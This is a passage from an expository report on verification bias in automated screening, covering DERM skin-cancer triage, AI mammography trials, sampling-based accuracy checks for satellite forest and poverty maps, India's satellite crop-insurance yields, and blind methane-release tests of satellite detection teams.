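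Under version A, 15.9% of all Birmingham cases had a recorded skin cancer, compared with 8.0% under version B. In West Suffolk the share fell from 15.5% to 9.7%. The software update couldn't have changed how many patients had cancer. Anderson and colleagues suspected that many of the later patients were still waiting for a biopsy or its result when the researchers collected the data.

This objection applies to version B's best result. Hospital dermatologists discharged 270 of the 734 patients whose discharge the second readers had overturned. The other 464 remained under investigation or treatment, and if some of them had not yet had a biopsy, the count of zero cancers was provisional. Missing results for lesions that DERM had flagged would matter less, since they could only have increased the number of cancers it detected.

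In their commentary, Anderson and colleagues also objected to leaving unusual moles out of the calculation for benign lesions, because telling these moles apart from melanoma is one of the harder tasks in the field. At Birmingham, version B had a reported specificity of 73.4% for benign lesions, but it classified only 78 of 193 unusual moles as non-malignant. They concluded that the study did not support using the software alone. One of the three commentators had received fees from another company working on skin imaging.

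### The company's later data

Part of the company's defense was already in the original paper. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged differential verification but called it nearly universal in skin-cancer research, because it would be unethical to biopsy every patient. They also noted that about 80% of patients referred to the two hospitals for suspected skin cancer had gone through the service.

The closest thing to a reply since then is *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, a poster by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, who all work for Skin Analytics. It covers 150,854 patients seen between December 2023 and November 2025. Sensitivity ranged from 94.6% to 98.1% depending on lesion type, and the negative predictive value was 99.5% for skin cancer and 99.9% for melanoma. The data include 9,643 skin cancers, so chance affects these results much less than it did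 those of the two-hospital study.

The poster states that a dermatologist gave every lesion a second reading "to avoid verification bias". This prevents the crudest form of the bias, in which nobody looks at cleared cases. It leaves differential verification in place, because benign lesions without a biopsy still had only a dermatologist's diagnosis as their reference standard. Specificity also depended heavily on the choice of cases. DERM correctly labeled 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists diagnosed as benign by eye, but only 23.7% of those that a biopsy showed to be benign. Some gap is natural because dermatologists biopsy the lesions that worry them, but a specificity based mainly on lesions diagnosed by eye would be a poor estimate of DERM's specificity on lesions worrying enough to biopsy.

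The data are also still incomplete. Of the 116,419 lesions that DERM assessed, 90,236 had a final outcome and more than a fifth did not.

Sensitivity of about 98% implies roughly 200 misses among the 9,643 cancers. The company could count them only because someone had rechecked the lesions that DERM cleared. A hospital that stops the second reading can no longer count misses this way. Skin Analytics' *Autonomous AI in action* (2025) announced that Chelsea and Westminster Hospital, whose service had assessed more than 10,000 patients since 2022, was moving to discharge without review by its dermatology team.

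### NICE's judgment and conditions

The most independent assessment comes from NICE, which ran no new study. The company gave it data on 85,955 lesions from NHS services, in which sensitivity was 97% for cancer and 95% for melanoma. According to NICE, only 27,747 of those lesions had been through hospital assessment with a recent version of DERM and had outcomes usable for calculating sensitivity. Using data from Edge Health, NICE's outside assessors estimated that if DERM alone has a sensitivity of 95%, review by a health professional could raise it to around 98%.

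In the comparative studies, the committee found only a lack of evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists. A panel that later considered complaints about the committee's process summarized this finding by saying that DERM "would not miss more cancers" than dermatologists. That is a stronger claim, which overlapping uncertainty ranges can't establish.

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company gathers more evidence. The company must confirm every year that it is gathering this evidence, and NICE may withdraw the guidance if it isn't. Hospitals must monitor DERM's performance regularly and use extra safeguards where necessary, such as national governance rules or professional review.

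Like NHS England, NICE wants a human to review cases involving black or brown skin. The two-hospital study shows why, as it had final diagnoses for only 94 lesions from patients with the two darkest skin types, including one basal cell carcinoma and one early-stage cancer confined to the skin's surface. DERM referred both, but two cases are too few to estimate its sensitivity.

According to the guidance, assessment with DERM and a virtual review by NHS staff costs £38.20 per referral, or £35.90 if the hospital shares its biopsy results. The company is in effect paying £2.30 per referral for feedback, but those results will come mostly from lesions that DERM flagged. An arrangement meant to find misses would also have to pay for information about the patients the hospital sent home.

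### Cancers that appear after a clear result

Breast screening has a better source of such information in *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next mammogram is due, a year or more later. These cancers can be found even if neither the screening software nor the radiologist who read the original image suspected anything. For instance, a woman may feel a lump, or a scan for another purpose may show the cancer.

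In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, a study of women with previous breast surgery or biopsy markers, 8 of 18 interval cancers were found as lumps that could be felt, 9 by MRI, and 1 by accident on a chest scan. Half the women were diagnosed more than 239 days after the clear mammogram. The AI tool had marked the right place in only 3 of the 18 original images, which suggests that rechecking the images with that software would have recovered few of the misses.

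The largest randomized test of AI against this outcome is MASAI, a Swedish trial that assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination. In the AI group, software scored each examination's risk, sent it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the method cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

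Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 cancers) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the standard group (93 cancers). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the AI method passed. The trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes increases of up to 18%.

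Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, and the rest came from fewer interval cancers. But screening can also find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused symptoms. Finding more of these raises measured sensitivity without preventing any later diagnosis, so the interval cancer rate is more direct evidence of harmful misses.

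Even so, an interval cancer isn't always a miss. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the original images of 46 interval cancers and judged that 8 were clear misses, 19 had shown only slight signs, and 19 had not been visible. Counting all 46 as errors would overstate the readers' failures. Randomization largely solves this problem in MASAI, because cancers that were too new to see should be about equally common in both groups.

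The length of follow-up also affects the result. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's software on 115,973 old NHS mammograms, using 39 months of subsequent records. Measured against these records, the first human reader had a sensitivity of 43.7% and the software 54.1%. The study counted cancers over a longer period and measured one reader rather than a whole screening process, so these low figures don't show that NHS radiologists are much worse than Swedish ones. The software flagged 25% of the interval cancers, which shows that researchers can find misses without a new trial by using old images with known later outcomes.

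For a new system, though, counting interval cancers takes years. MASAI enrolled its first women in April 2021 and completed its two-year follow-up by December 2025, and its interval cancer results were published in January 2026. England launched a trial of AI-aided screening in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. Women in England are normally screened every three years, so a full count of interval cancers is unlikely before about 2032, by which time hospitals may well have replaced the software.

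### Mammograms that no one reads

A Spanish trial published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026 came closer to removing the radiologist. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues applied two methods to the same 31,301 women. Under the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. Under the AI method, software called Transpara classified low-risk mammograms as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's help.

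The AI method reduced reading by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 for standard reading. It also called back more women for further tests, 5.5% compared with 4.8%. Because radiologists read every mammogram under the standard method, the researchers could see cancers in mammograms that the software had cleared. Using both methods on every woman is an expensive way to run a clinic, but during a trial it solves the problem of untested negatives, except for cancers that both methods miss.

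*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from ScreenPoint Medical, the maker of Transpara, reports that the AI method missed 11 cancers and the standard method missed 54. These counts are hard to reconcile with the published detection rates, which imply that the AI method found about 31 more cancers, not 43. The counts may therefore not include every cancer that each method missed. Even a complete count of cancers that only one method found would exclude those that both missed. Finding them would require data on interval cancers.

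The company also says that regulators in the US and Europe have not cleared Transpara for autonomous use. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* quotes the researchers as saying that programs would need extra quality checks if radiologists stopped reviewing a large share of exams.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study that used existing records of 30,724 examinations. The study estimated that AI triage could reduce human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of screen-detected cancers. Radiologists had already found all of these cancers, so the 2.7% is the share of their detections that AI triage would miss. It excludes cancers that both the radiologists and the software would miss.

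*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published up to 2025, concluded that the evidence did not support replacing the radiologist. Interval cancer results were then still pending for every trial. MASAI has since produced some, but its method had radiologists read every image. The Spanish trial tested reading without radiologists, and its published results cover cancers found at screening.

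### Tracing discharged patients through a cancer registry

Patients whom DERM discharges have no next screening round at which someone would check the lesion again. A cancer registry, which collects diagnoses from across a country or region, could supply the missing outcomes. The hospital would send the registry a list of everyone discharged on DERM's verdict, and the registry would match their NHS numbers against later skin-cancer diagnoses. This would find patients who went to another hospital, returned through a routine appointment, or never blamed the first assessment.

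To match patients to the registry, the hospital has to fix the follow-up period in advance and record where on the body each lesion was, because a new melanoma on the arm is not evidence that DERM misread a mole on the back. It also has to allow for patients who die or move away, delays in registration, and any type of skin cancer that the registry records incompletely. A match is a reason to retrieve the original photograph. For cancers found on a second visit, Thomas and colleagues describe a suitable review in which three dermatologists and an AI expert judge whether the cancer was probably already there on the first.

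A registry count alone would not show whether DERM does worse than a dermatologist, since dermatologists also discharge people who later turn out to have cancer. The hospital would need the same figure for similar patients whom dermatologists had discharged, ideally after randomly assigning patients to the two routes, as MASAI did.

NICE's three-year evidence period ends in May 2028, if counted from the guidance's publication in May 2025. The hospitals in South East England began introducing autonomous discharge in autumn 2026, so their first patients will not have two years of follow-up until autumn 2028, after the period ends. Chelsea and Westminster started earlier and could provide registry results in time, though from far fewer patients.

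## Choosing which places to visit

A forest agency can check within weeks whether land that a satellite map marks as intact forest really is intact, because someone can go and look, whereas a cancer registry takes years to reveal a melanoma that software missed. But the map may cover a million hectares, and an agency that can afford only a few hundred visits has to decide where to send people.

If the agency visits only places where the map shows clearing, it introduces verification bias because it won't learn about the clearing the map missed. It can find some misses by visiting places that look doubtful, but this doesn't show how common misses are. To estimate that, the agency needs a *probability sample*, in which it selects places at random and knows how likely each one was to be selected.

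### Why every place needs a chance

Suppose an agency inspects 1 in 10 of the fields its software flags for breaking a rule and 1 in 100 of the fields the software clears. If inspectors find 30 violations among the flagged fields and 4 among the cleared ones, the agency estimates 30 × 10 + 4 × 100 = 700 violations in all, 400 of them in fields the software cleared.

Fields can have different chances of a visit, as long as the agency knows those chances and none is zero. If the agency never visits fields that the software clears with high confidence, the estimate will be the same whether those fields contain no violations or thousands. Very small chances are a milder problem, but they make the estimate vary widely from one sample to the next. If a field has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a visit, finding one violation there adds 1,000 to the estimate.

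When a place has no chance of being inspected, the cause is often accidental. If inspectors can't reach a field or the owner refuses entry, they may visit a convenient field nearby instead, which leaves remote fields with no chance of inspection even though the plan gave them one. It is better to record the missed field as unresolved and calculate the result twice, once assuming that all such fields are sound and once assuming that none are. Inspectors also have to visit while the evidence lasts, which is easier with tree stumps than with a methane leak that may stop before anyone arrives.

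### How many visits are enough

If a share p of the cleared places are misses, the chance that n random visits find none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if n visits find no misses, the agency can be 95% confident that the true share is below roughly 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. After 300 visits with no misses, the upper bound is 1%. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 cleared places are misses takes about 3,000 visits with no misses. If one of the 3,000 visits finds a miss, the bound rises to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the agency would need about 4,700 visits in total, with no second miss, to reach its target.

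The number of visits required hardly depends on how many places there are. A country with 10 million cleared fields needs the same 3,000 visits as one with a million, so checking a huge automated survey can cost little per field. A district with 10,000 fields still needs about 2,600 visits, so it would do better to pool its sample with similar districts or accept a weaker guarantee.

The rule assumes that visitors recognize every miss. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. The bound also applies only to the sampled area as a whole. If 30 of the 3,000 visits were in one province, they can rule out a miss rate there above about 10%, but not one above 1 in 1,000. Tyukavina, Stehman and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Land Cover and Change Map Accuracy Assessment and Area Estimation Good Practices*, guidance for an international committee of satellite operators. They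 encourage people who use a global map for one region to test it there, because accuracy varies from place to place.

### From a map to an area

Agencies often want to know how much forest has been lost. Suppose an agency's map shows 20,000 hectares cleared and 980,000 still forested. The agency draws a separate random sample from each class (*stratified sampling*) and visits every selected point.

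| Map class | Area (hectares) | Points visited | Points really cleared | Estimated clearing (hectares) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cleared | 20,000 | 100 | 85 | 17,000 |
| Forest | 980,000 | 400 | 4 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 500 | 89 | 26,800 |

The map's forest class is right 99% of the time, but it covers so much land that the 1% labeled wrongly contains more than a third of the clearing. The map's sensitivity is 63% (17,000 of 26,800).

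To find the uncertainty, let A be the area of a class, p the share of its points that were really cleared, and n the number of points. The variance of each class's estimate is

A² p(1 − p) / (n − 1).

The standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 720 hectares for the cleared class and 4,880 for the forest class. Adding the two variances and taking the square root gives a standard error of 4,930 hectares for the total. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from roughly 17,100 to 36,500 hectares.

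That interval includes the map's figure of 20,000, so the sample doesn't prove that the map undercounts clearing overall. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the forest class, where the estimate depends on four points. Visiting 1,600 forest points instead of 400 would narrow the margin from about 9,700 hectares to 5,000, if the rates stayed the same.

*Impact of sample size allocation when using stratified random sampling* (2012) explains that agencies often give mapped change a disproportionately large share of the sample. This helps them measure how often the map is right about change, but it may not suit estimating the area of change. If the agency divided its 500 visits equally, the margin of error on the accuracy of the cleared class would shrink from 7 to 4.4 percentage points, but the margin on the area would grow to about 12,100 hectares.

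A lucky sample can mislead even more. If none of the 400 forest points had been cleared, the variance formula would give the forest class an uncertainty of zero, and the agency would announce 17,000 hectares, give or take 1,400. By the rule of three, up to 0.75% of the forest class, or 7,350 hectares, could still have been cleared.

Olofsson, Foody and colleagues set out much of this procedure in *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change* (2014). They recommend estimating areas from the sample's reference labels, giving confidence intervals for both accuracy and area, examining errors in the labels, and documenting any departure from good practice that could affect the results. Tyukavina and colleagues add that counting map pixels is an unacceptable way to estimate area. They want at least 30% of a mapping project's budget to go to accuracy assessment, and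 they call a map without one "just a prototype or an untested hypothesis". A model's own measure of its uncertainty doesn't count as an assessment. They also found that many published maps have poorly described methods and unpublished reference data, so outsiders can't verify the accuracy figures.

### Reference labels read from other images

In the example, someone visited each point. In much satellite mapping, the "reference" label comes from a person looking at a sharper image or a series of images over time. This is cheaper than a visit and may be good enough for a large clearing. It is a weak check where the reference images have the same limits as those used to make the map, such as when cloud blocks the view or a closed canopy hides the removal of trees beneath it.

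If the interpreter wrongly labels 1% of the intact points in the forest class as cleared, about four more points count as clearing and the estimate rises from 26,800 to about 36,500 hectares. If the interpreter instead overlooks two of the four clearings that the map missed, the estimate drops to 21,900 hectares and the map appears more accurate than it is. As with the roof reviewers, visiting only the points where the interpreter and the map disagree would reveal the wrongly labeled points but not the overlooked clearings.

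Tyukavina and colleagues think the quality of reference data and its independence from the map matter more than its quantity. One affordable compromise is to have interpreters label every point without seeing the map, then send people to a random subset that includes points where everyone agrees. The agency can use these visits to measure the interpreters' errors and adjust the results from the larger sample.

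### Correcting many predictions with a few surveys

Poverty maps estimate a quantity, such as the share of households below a poverty line, whereas forest maps show only whether forest is present. Researchers train models to predict this quantity from satellite images, in which roofs, roads and night lights give some indication of wealth. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) note that such predictions increasingly supplement accurate survey data, and warn that prediction errors can undermine the conclusions drawn.

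*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos et al., 2023) describes a method of the same name that uses a small number of true labels to correct a large number of machine labels. The method measures the prediction errors on cases with known answers and adjusts the overall estimate for them. Suppose a model has predicted the poverty rate in each of a country's 10,000 villages, and surveyors have visited 200 villages chosen at random.

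1. In the 9,800 villages without a survey, the model's predictions average 30%.
2. In the 200 surveyed villages, the true rate averages 38%, while the model predicted 31%. The model is therefore 7 percentage points too low on average.
3. The corrected estimate for the country is 30 + 7 = 37%.
4. The uncertainty depends mainly on how much the model's *errors* vary between villages, and much less on how much poverty itself varies.

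The gain in precision comes from the fourth step. If true poverty rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 200 surveys alone give a margin of error of about 2.8 points. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, combining the surveys with the model's estimates reduces the margin to about 1.4 points. Getting the same precision without the model would take about 800 surveys.

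The forest estimate followed the same logic. It was the 20,000 hectares on the map, minus 3,000 that the visits showed to be wrong, plus 9,800 that the map had missed.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula. With U unlabeled cases, L labeled ones, a true value Z and a prediction g, the estimate is

(λ/U) Σ g + (1/L) Σ (Z − λg),

where the first sum covers the unlabeled cases and the second the labeled ones. The number λ controls how much the estimate relies on the model. At λ = 1 it gives the calculation above, and at λ = 0 it ignores the model and averages the surveys. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is badly biased. A poor choice can still make it less precise, because an erratic model adds noise. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by choosing λ from the data.

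*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives the number of true labels needed for a given level of precision, and warns that people who treat predictions as true labels will plan too few surveys. For a simple average with a very large number of predictions, the fraction of surveys saved is about the square of the correlation between predictions and truth. A correlation of 0.87 saves about three-quarters of the surveys, while 0.5 saves only a quarter. Many satellite models would probably be more useful for reducing the number of surveys needed than for replacing surveys entirely.

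The surveyed villages also can't be ones the model was trained on, since a model usually does better on its training examples and its errors there would look too small. Zrnic and Candès's method avoids this problem by training several models, each without part of the labeled data, and measuring each model's errors on the part left out of its training. They found that this gave more precise results than permanently setting some labels aside for training.

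None of this works if the labeled cases are unrepresentative in ways the analyst doesn't know. Suppose the surveyors visit only villages near paved roads, where the model's estimate is only 2 points too low. The corrected estimate becomes 32%, with a margin of error of perhaps 1.4 points, although the true figure is about 37%. Surveying more roadside villages would shrink the margin but leave the estimate wrong. If remote villages had a smaller but known chance of selection, the analyst could give them more weight and recover the right correction. If they had no chance of selection, nothing in the data would show that the correction was too small.

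Even a valid correction applies only to the average. The model's estimate may be 20 points too low in one village and 6 points too high in the next, and adding the average correction of 7 points leaves both wrong. A ministry can use the corrected average to report national poverty, but it would need other evidence before denying aid to a particular village.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

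A random sample measures how often the system fails, but some types of failure may be too rare to appear in it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next case will contain a type of failure not yet seen. The tester can recalculate the limit after every case and stop as soon as it is low enough. Ordinary 95% confidence limits don't allow this, because a tester who keeps checking and stops at the first good result will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

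Their method imagines a gambler who bets that the chance of a new type of failure is below some level, say 1 in 1,000. The gambler gains a little money on each case without a new type of failure and loses money on each case with one. At the largest allowed bet, 3,000 cases in a row without a new type multiply the money by about 20. If the true chance were 1 in 1,000 or more, the gambler would have at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the money by 20, so the tester can reject that possibility with 95% confidence, as with the rule of three. But one new type of failure would wipe out 99.9% of the money, so Li and colleagues divide it among bets of different sizes that start at different times. This makes the method slower than the rule of three when there are no failures, but much better able to recover from early failures, which are almost all of new types.

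They tested the method on records of AI coding agents, whose failures they had sorted into 538 types. When every session had a true label, getting the chance of a new type below 10% took an average of 3,045 sessions. A version that combined an automated labeler with true labels for a sample of sessions needed only 896 true labels but 8,943 sessions. A third version, which used the labeler's uncertainty to decide when to ask for a true label, needed 3,297 true labels, more than when every session had one.

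That exchange could suit satellite monitoring, where images of every field already exist and visits are the main expense. But the guarantee may not carry over. It requires that every true failure have some chance of being labeled correctly, since otherwise the labeler could keep missing the same type. If the test cases differ from those the system will meet in use, the tester must also know by how much, and a new crop disease would change the cases unpredictably. A 10% chance of meeting a new type of failure is also a loose standard for most inspections.

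### When the surveys stop

The best-known source of household data in poorer countries is the Demographic and Health Surveys, or DHS. According to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*, the program has run nationally representative surveys in more than 90 countries, roughly every five years in each. They cover births, child deaths, education, income and water supply, and have served as an independent check on official records. Researchers often use DHS data to train and test satellite poverty models.

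The US government paid for most of this until early 2025, when it canceled a $236.8 million contract with ICF, the company that runs the program. Devex's *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* reports that the cancellation halted more than two dozen surveys under way.

The DHS Program has partly recovered. A three-year emergency grant from the Gates Foundation began in July 2025 and focuses on keeping the website running, preserving free access to the data, and completing some surveys. Other donors and host countries are paying to finish selected surveys, but the interim funding doesn't cover everything the program used to do. In May 2026, specialists at a population conference were still discussing how to build a sustainable survey system, according to PRB's *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program*.

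No one seems to have published a measurement yet of how much the cut has harmed satellite poverty maps. Existing maps are still as accurate as before for the years when surveyors collected their labels, and researchers can still download the old data. The harm should appear gradually, as maps of later years rely on surveys from earlier ones.

In the village example, suppose the surveys took place in 2022 and a government reuses the 7-point correction in 2027. By then food prices have risen and true poverty has gone from 37% to 42%, but the roofs and roads look the same. The model still predicts 30%, so the corrected estimate is still 37%, with the same calculated margin of 1.4 points, and nothing in the calculation shows that the correction is out of date. A new survey of even 50 random villages, with a margin of about 2.8 points around the model's average error, would probably reveal the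 change. A few small surveys, spread across countries and years, might preserve more of the maps' value than one large survey every decade, although they could not replace the detailed health data that the DHS also collects.

### Weighing crops in India

India's crop insurance program, Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana, still collects ground truth on a vast scale, but states now combine it with satellite estimates. The program had insured 24.1 million farmers for the 2026 monsoon season by late August, according to *Pradhan Mantri Fasal Bima Yojana* (2026), a summary from the government's press office, PIB.

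For most losses, the program pays according to the average yield in an area, usually a village council's territory, rather than each farm's yield. Officials estimate that average with *crop-cutting experiments*. They choose fields at random, mark out a small plot in each, harvest it, and weigh the crop. An area generally needs 8 to 24 of these experiments per crop, and India carries out more than a million a year, according to *Implementation of Yield Estimation System based on Technology (YES-TECH) in Madhya Pradesh* (Mahaur and Khurana, 2026), a report from the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi.

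If the yield falls below a threshold based on past harvests, farmers receive

(threshold − actual yield) / threshold × sum insured.

Since 2023, the YES-TECH system has supplied a second estimate of actual yield from satellite images, weather data and crop models. States that adopt it must give it a weight of at least 30%, with crop cuts making up the rest. Mahaur and Khurana list five states at 30%, including Rajasthan and Tamil Nadu, and three at 40% (Haryana, Maharashtra and Uttar Pradesh). PIB reported in August 2026 that the weight had risen to as much as 50% in some states. Madhya Pradesh gave satellite-based estimates a weight of 100% for soybean, rice and wheat.

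The choice of weight can matter more to a farmer than the weather. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 kilograms per hectare and the sum insured is 42,000 rupees per hectare. Crop cuts show a yield of 600 kilograms per hectare, and the satellite system estimates 900.

| Weight on satellite estimate | Yield used (kg per hectare) | Payment (rupees per hectare) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 600 | 16,800 |
| 30% | 690 | 13,020 |
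| 50% | 750 | 10,500 |
| 100% | 900 | 4,200 |

Averaging the two estimates can reduce random error, but it doesn't remove bias from either. If the satellite estimate gets a 30% weight, the average includes 30% of the satellite system's error and 70% of any error introduced by manipulating the crop cuts. Prediction-powered inference instead uses trustworthy crop cuts to measure the satellite system's average error and subtract it.

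The two estimates sometimes differ widely. In Down To Earth's *Can technology make India's crop insurance payouts more accurate* (2026), Vinaykumar Awate, a Maharashtra agriculture official, describes "tremendous variations" in some districts and suggests an independent analysis.

In Madhya Pradesh, farmers complained of soybean plants that looked healthy from above but had empty pods. A local agriculture officer confirmed several such cases to Mahaur and Khurana. State officials answered that the cause was probably poor seed or farm management, but that explanation doesn't show whether the satellite system detected the low yield. The insurers' own remote-sensing teams acknowledged that the estimates could be off by 20% to 30%.

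Payments have fallen in the districts where farmers are angriest. Down To Earth's *Beyond the lens* (2026) reports that monsoon-season payments in Bhopal, Sehore and Vidisha dropped from 2.18 billion rupees in 2018 to 552 million in 2024. That comparison begins five years before YES-TECH and doesn't adjust for the weather, so it can't show how much of the fall is due to satellites. IANS's *MP CM transfers Rs 1,460 crore crop insurance to farmers* (2026) reports that the state paid 14.6 billion rupees to 1.05 million farmers for the 2025 monsoon season. Protests still continued, and in September 2026 more than 200 tractors joined a rally in Bhopal district over crop damage, satellite surveys and unpaid claims, according to Free Press Journal's *Over 200 Tractors Hit Roads As Farmers Rally Against Satellite-Based Crop Surveys* (2026).

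Insurers and officials told Mahaur and Khurana that the old crop cuts were to blame, because influential farmers used to persuade local officials to record understated yields. This brought larger payments at the time but lowered the thresholds for later years. In the report's illustration, a farmer with a current yield of 750 kilograms receives about 10,470 rupees per hectare if the recorded past yields are normal, but only about 680 if they are understated.

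Mahaur and Khurana accept this as the main reason for the smaller payments. Small farmers also described such favoritism, so it probably happened. But the evidence consists mostly of interviews, including about 50 farmers in 13 villages, and nobody compared the satellite estimates with carefully supervised crop cuts. The explanation also fits poorly with the report's account of the state's soybean model, which was trained on the same historical crop cuts. If those records understated yields, the model should tend to underestimate current yields too, which would push payments back up.

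As of August 2025, Madhya Pradesh had 130,989 ground-checking points, 53,714 of them for soybean. Field agents record crop height, foliage and soil moisture, but these observations don't measure yield, and a plant with empty pods could pass the check. District officials said agents sometimes did perfunctory checks to meet a target. A much smaller number of crop cuts, in which the harvest from a plot is weighed, would be better evidence. If the satellite system's errors have a standard deviation of 300 kilograms per hectare, 100 random crop cuts across a district would measure its average error to within about 60 kilograms per hectare.

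The central government's response to complaints shows how easily checks become selective. Rediff's *Crop Insurance Claims Probe Ordered* reports that the agriculture minister ordered an investigation in November 2025, after reports of payments as small as 1, 3, 5 and 21 rupees. The minister also called for field verification of very small payouts and a review of remote sensing accuracy, according to KNN India. Checking tiny payments may help the farmers who received them, but it involves no visits to farmers who received nothing or to areas where the system paid too much.

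Crop cuts need checking before anyone uses them as the reference standard. *Are India's official agricultural estimates correct?* (Sajwan, 2026) reports that the National Statistical Office found that nearly one in four were done in breach of scientific rules. The problems included untrained staff, poor supervision and frequent changes to the sample. MoSPI, the statistics ministry, has described a scheme in which its own and state staff supervise around 30,000 crop cuts at harvest. If staff choose those fields at random and weigh the crop without knowing the satellite estimate, comparing the measured and estimated yields would provide much of the independent analysis that Awate requested.

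## Testing with cases whose answer is known

Crop cuts work because the crop stays in the field until someone weighs it, but a methane leak may stop long before an inspector can reach the site. Researchers can instead release gas themselves through a flow meter, so they know the true emission rate before any satellite operator reports an estimate.

Planted cases are also an efficient way to study misses. A random sample may need thousands of visits to find a few problems that the system cleared, whereas a tester who plants 50 problems knows there are 50 to find. But the tester decides how hard those 50 are, so the share missed may differ from the miss rate in ordinary use.

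### Releasing methane under a satellite

Sherwin, El Abbadi and colleagues (2024), in *Single-blind test of nine methane-sensing satellite systems from three continents*, report a test in the Arizona desert in autumn 2022. It worked as follows:

1. At least 15 minutes before a satellite was due overhead, the researchers either started releasing metered natural gas from a stack or released nothing.
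2. Six teams from companies and universities analyzed the satellite data. They knew where the stack was and that releases would not exceed about 1.5 metric tons of methane an hour, but not whether gas was flowing on a given pass.
3. Each team reported whether it saw methane and estimated the rate, using wind speeds from weather models. It could then revise the estimate using wind measured at the site.
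4. The researchers revealed the true rates after every team had submitted its final answers.

The test is called single-blind because the analysts didn't know the answers but the people running it did.

The 82 passes produced 134 estimates, since several teams often analyzed the same image. In 13 cases the satellite had not taken an image. In the other 121, the teams correctly reported methane 46 times and missed it 41 times, a sensitivity of 53%. They correctly reported no methane the remaining 34 times and had no false alarms, but 34 blank results, many from shared images, are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of several percent.

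Releases ranged from 0.03 to about 1.5 tons an hour. Eight of the nine systems had a chance to detect gas, and each did so at least once. The ninth passed over at a rescheduled time when no gas was flowing. Sentinel-2 and Landsat, which cover most of the world's land but are less sensitive to methane, accounted for 25 of the 41 misses. Results from Sentinel-2 data also depended on who analyzed them. The company Orbio Earth classified every valid case correctly, while a team from Nanjing University detected none of the releases.

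The teams were less reliable at estimating quantity. Only 55% of their estimates were within 50% of the true rate, and the estimates ranged from 56% to 456% of it. After submitting its results, the satellite company Maxar discovered that it had misinterpreted an outdated library of spectral data, which had probably made its estimates 2.3 times too high. Comparing its estimates with the metered rates gives almost exactly the same factor. Maxar's estimates rose and fell with the true rates, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed the error.

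The teams were also too confident. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate only 70% of the time. When they switched to wind measured at the site, their average error fell, but their intervals contained the true rate only 52% of the time.

### A year of blind tests

*Unlocking credible space-based methane sensing through a year-long single-blind test* describes a larger test that researchers from Stanford and the University of Michigan ran throughout 2025. The test involved 12 satellite systems and 15 analysis teams, and about a third of the trials were blank. One satellite, MethaneSAT, failed in June, and its team submitted no results.

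Satellites built to detect methane did well. Carbon Mapper, a nonprofit, detected all 31 releases for which its Tanager-1 satellite had usable data. GHGSat, a company with its own satellites, detected 47 of 51. But clouds or missed acquisitions ruled out 47 of GHGSat's 107 opportunities, even in the desert, and a regulator estimating how many leaks will go unnoticed has to count those too.

With Sentinel-2, results again depended on who analyzed the data.

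| Team | Share of releases detected | Share of blank scenes flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Orbio Earth | 76% | 55% |
| Geolabe | 62% | 8% |
| Momentick | 54% | 19% |
| ARKA | 29% | 21% |
| Kayrros | 17% | 0% |
| UN methane observatory | 2% | 0% |
| Nanjing University | 0% | 0% |

Geolabe and ARKA took part for only one quarter, so their figures rest on fewer cases.

Across all satellites, AI-based methods raised false alarms on 58 of 302 blank scenes (19.2%), compared with 13 of 317 (4.1%) for other methods. The difference was statistically significant for Sentinel-2 and Landsat but not for the other satellites. These results are weak evidence about AI in general, because Orbio Earth and Momentick produced 57 of the 58 false alarms, and some of the teams that raised none had detected almost nothing. Because the signal is so faint, much of the difference may come from how willing each team was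 to report a doubtful plume.

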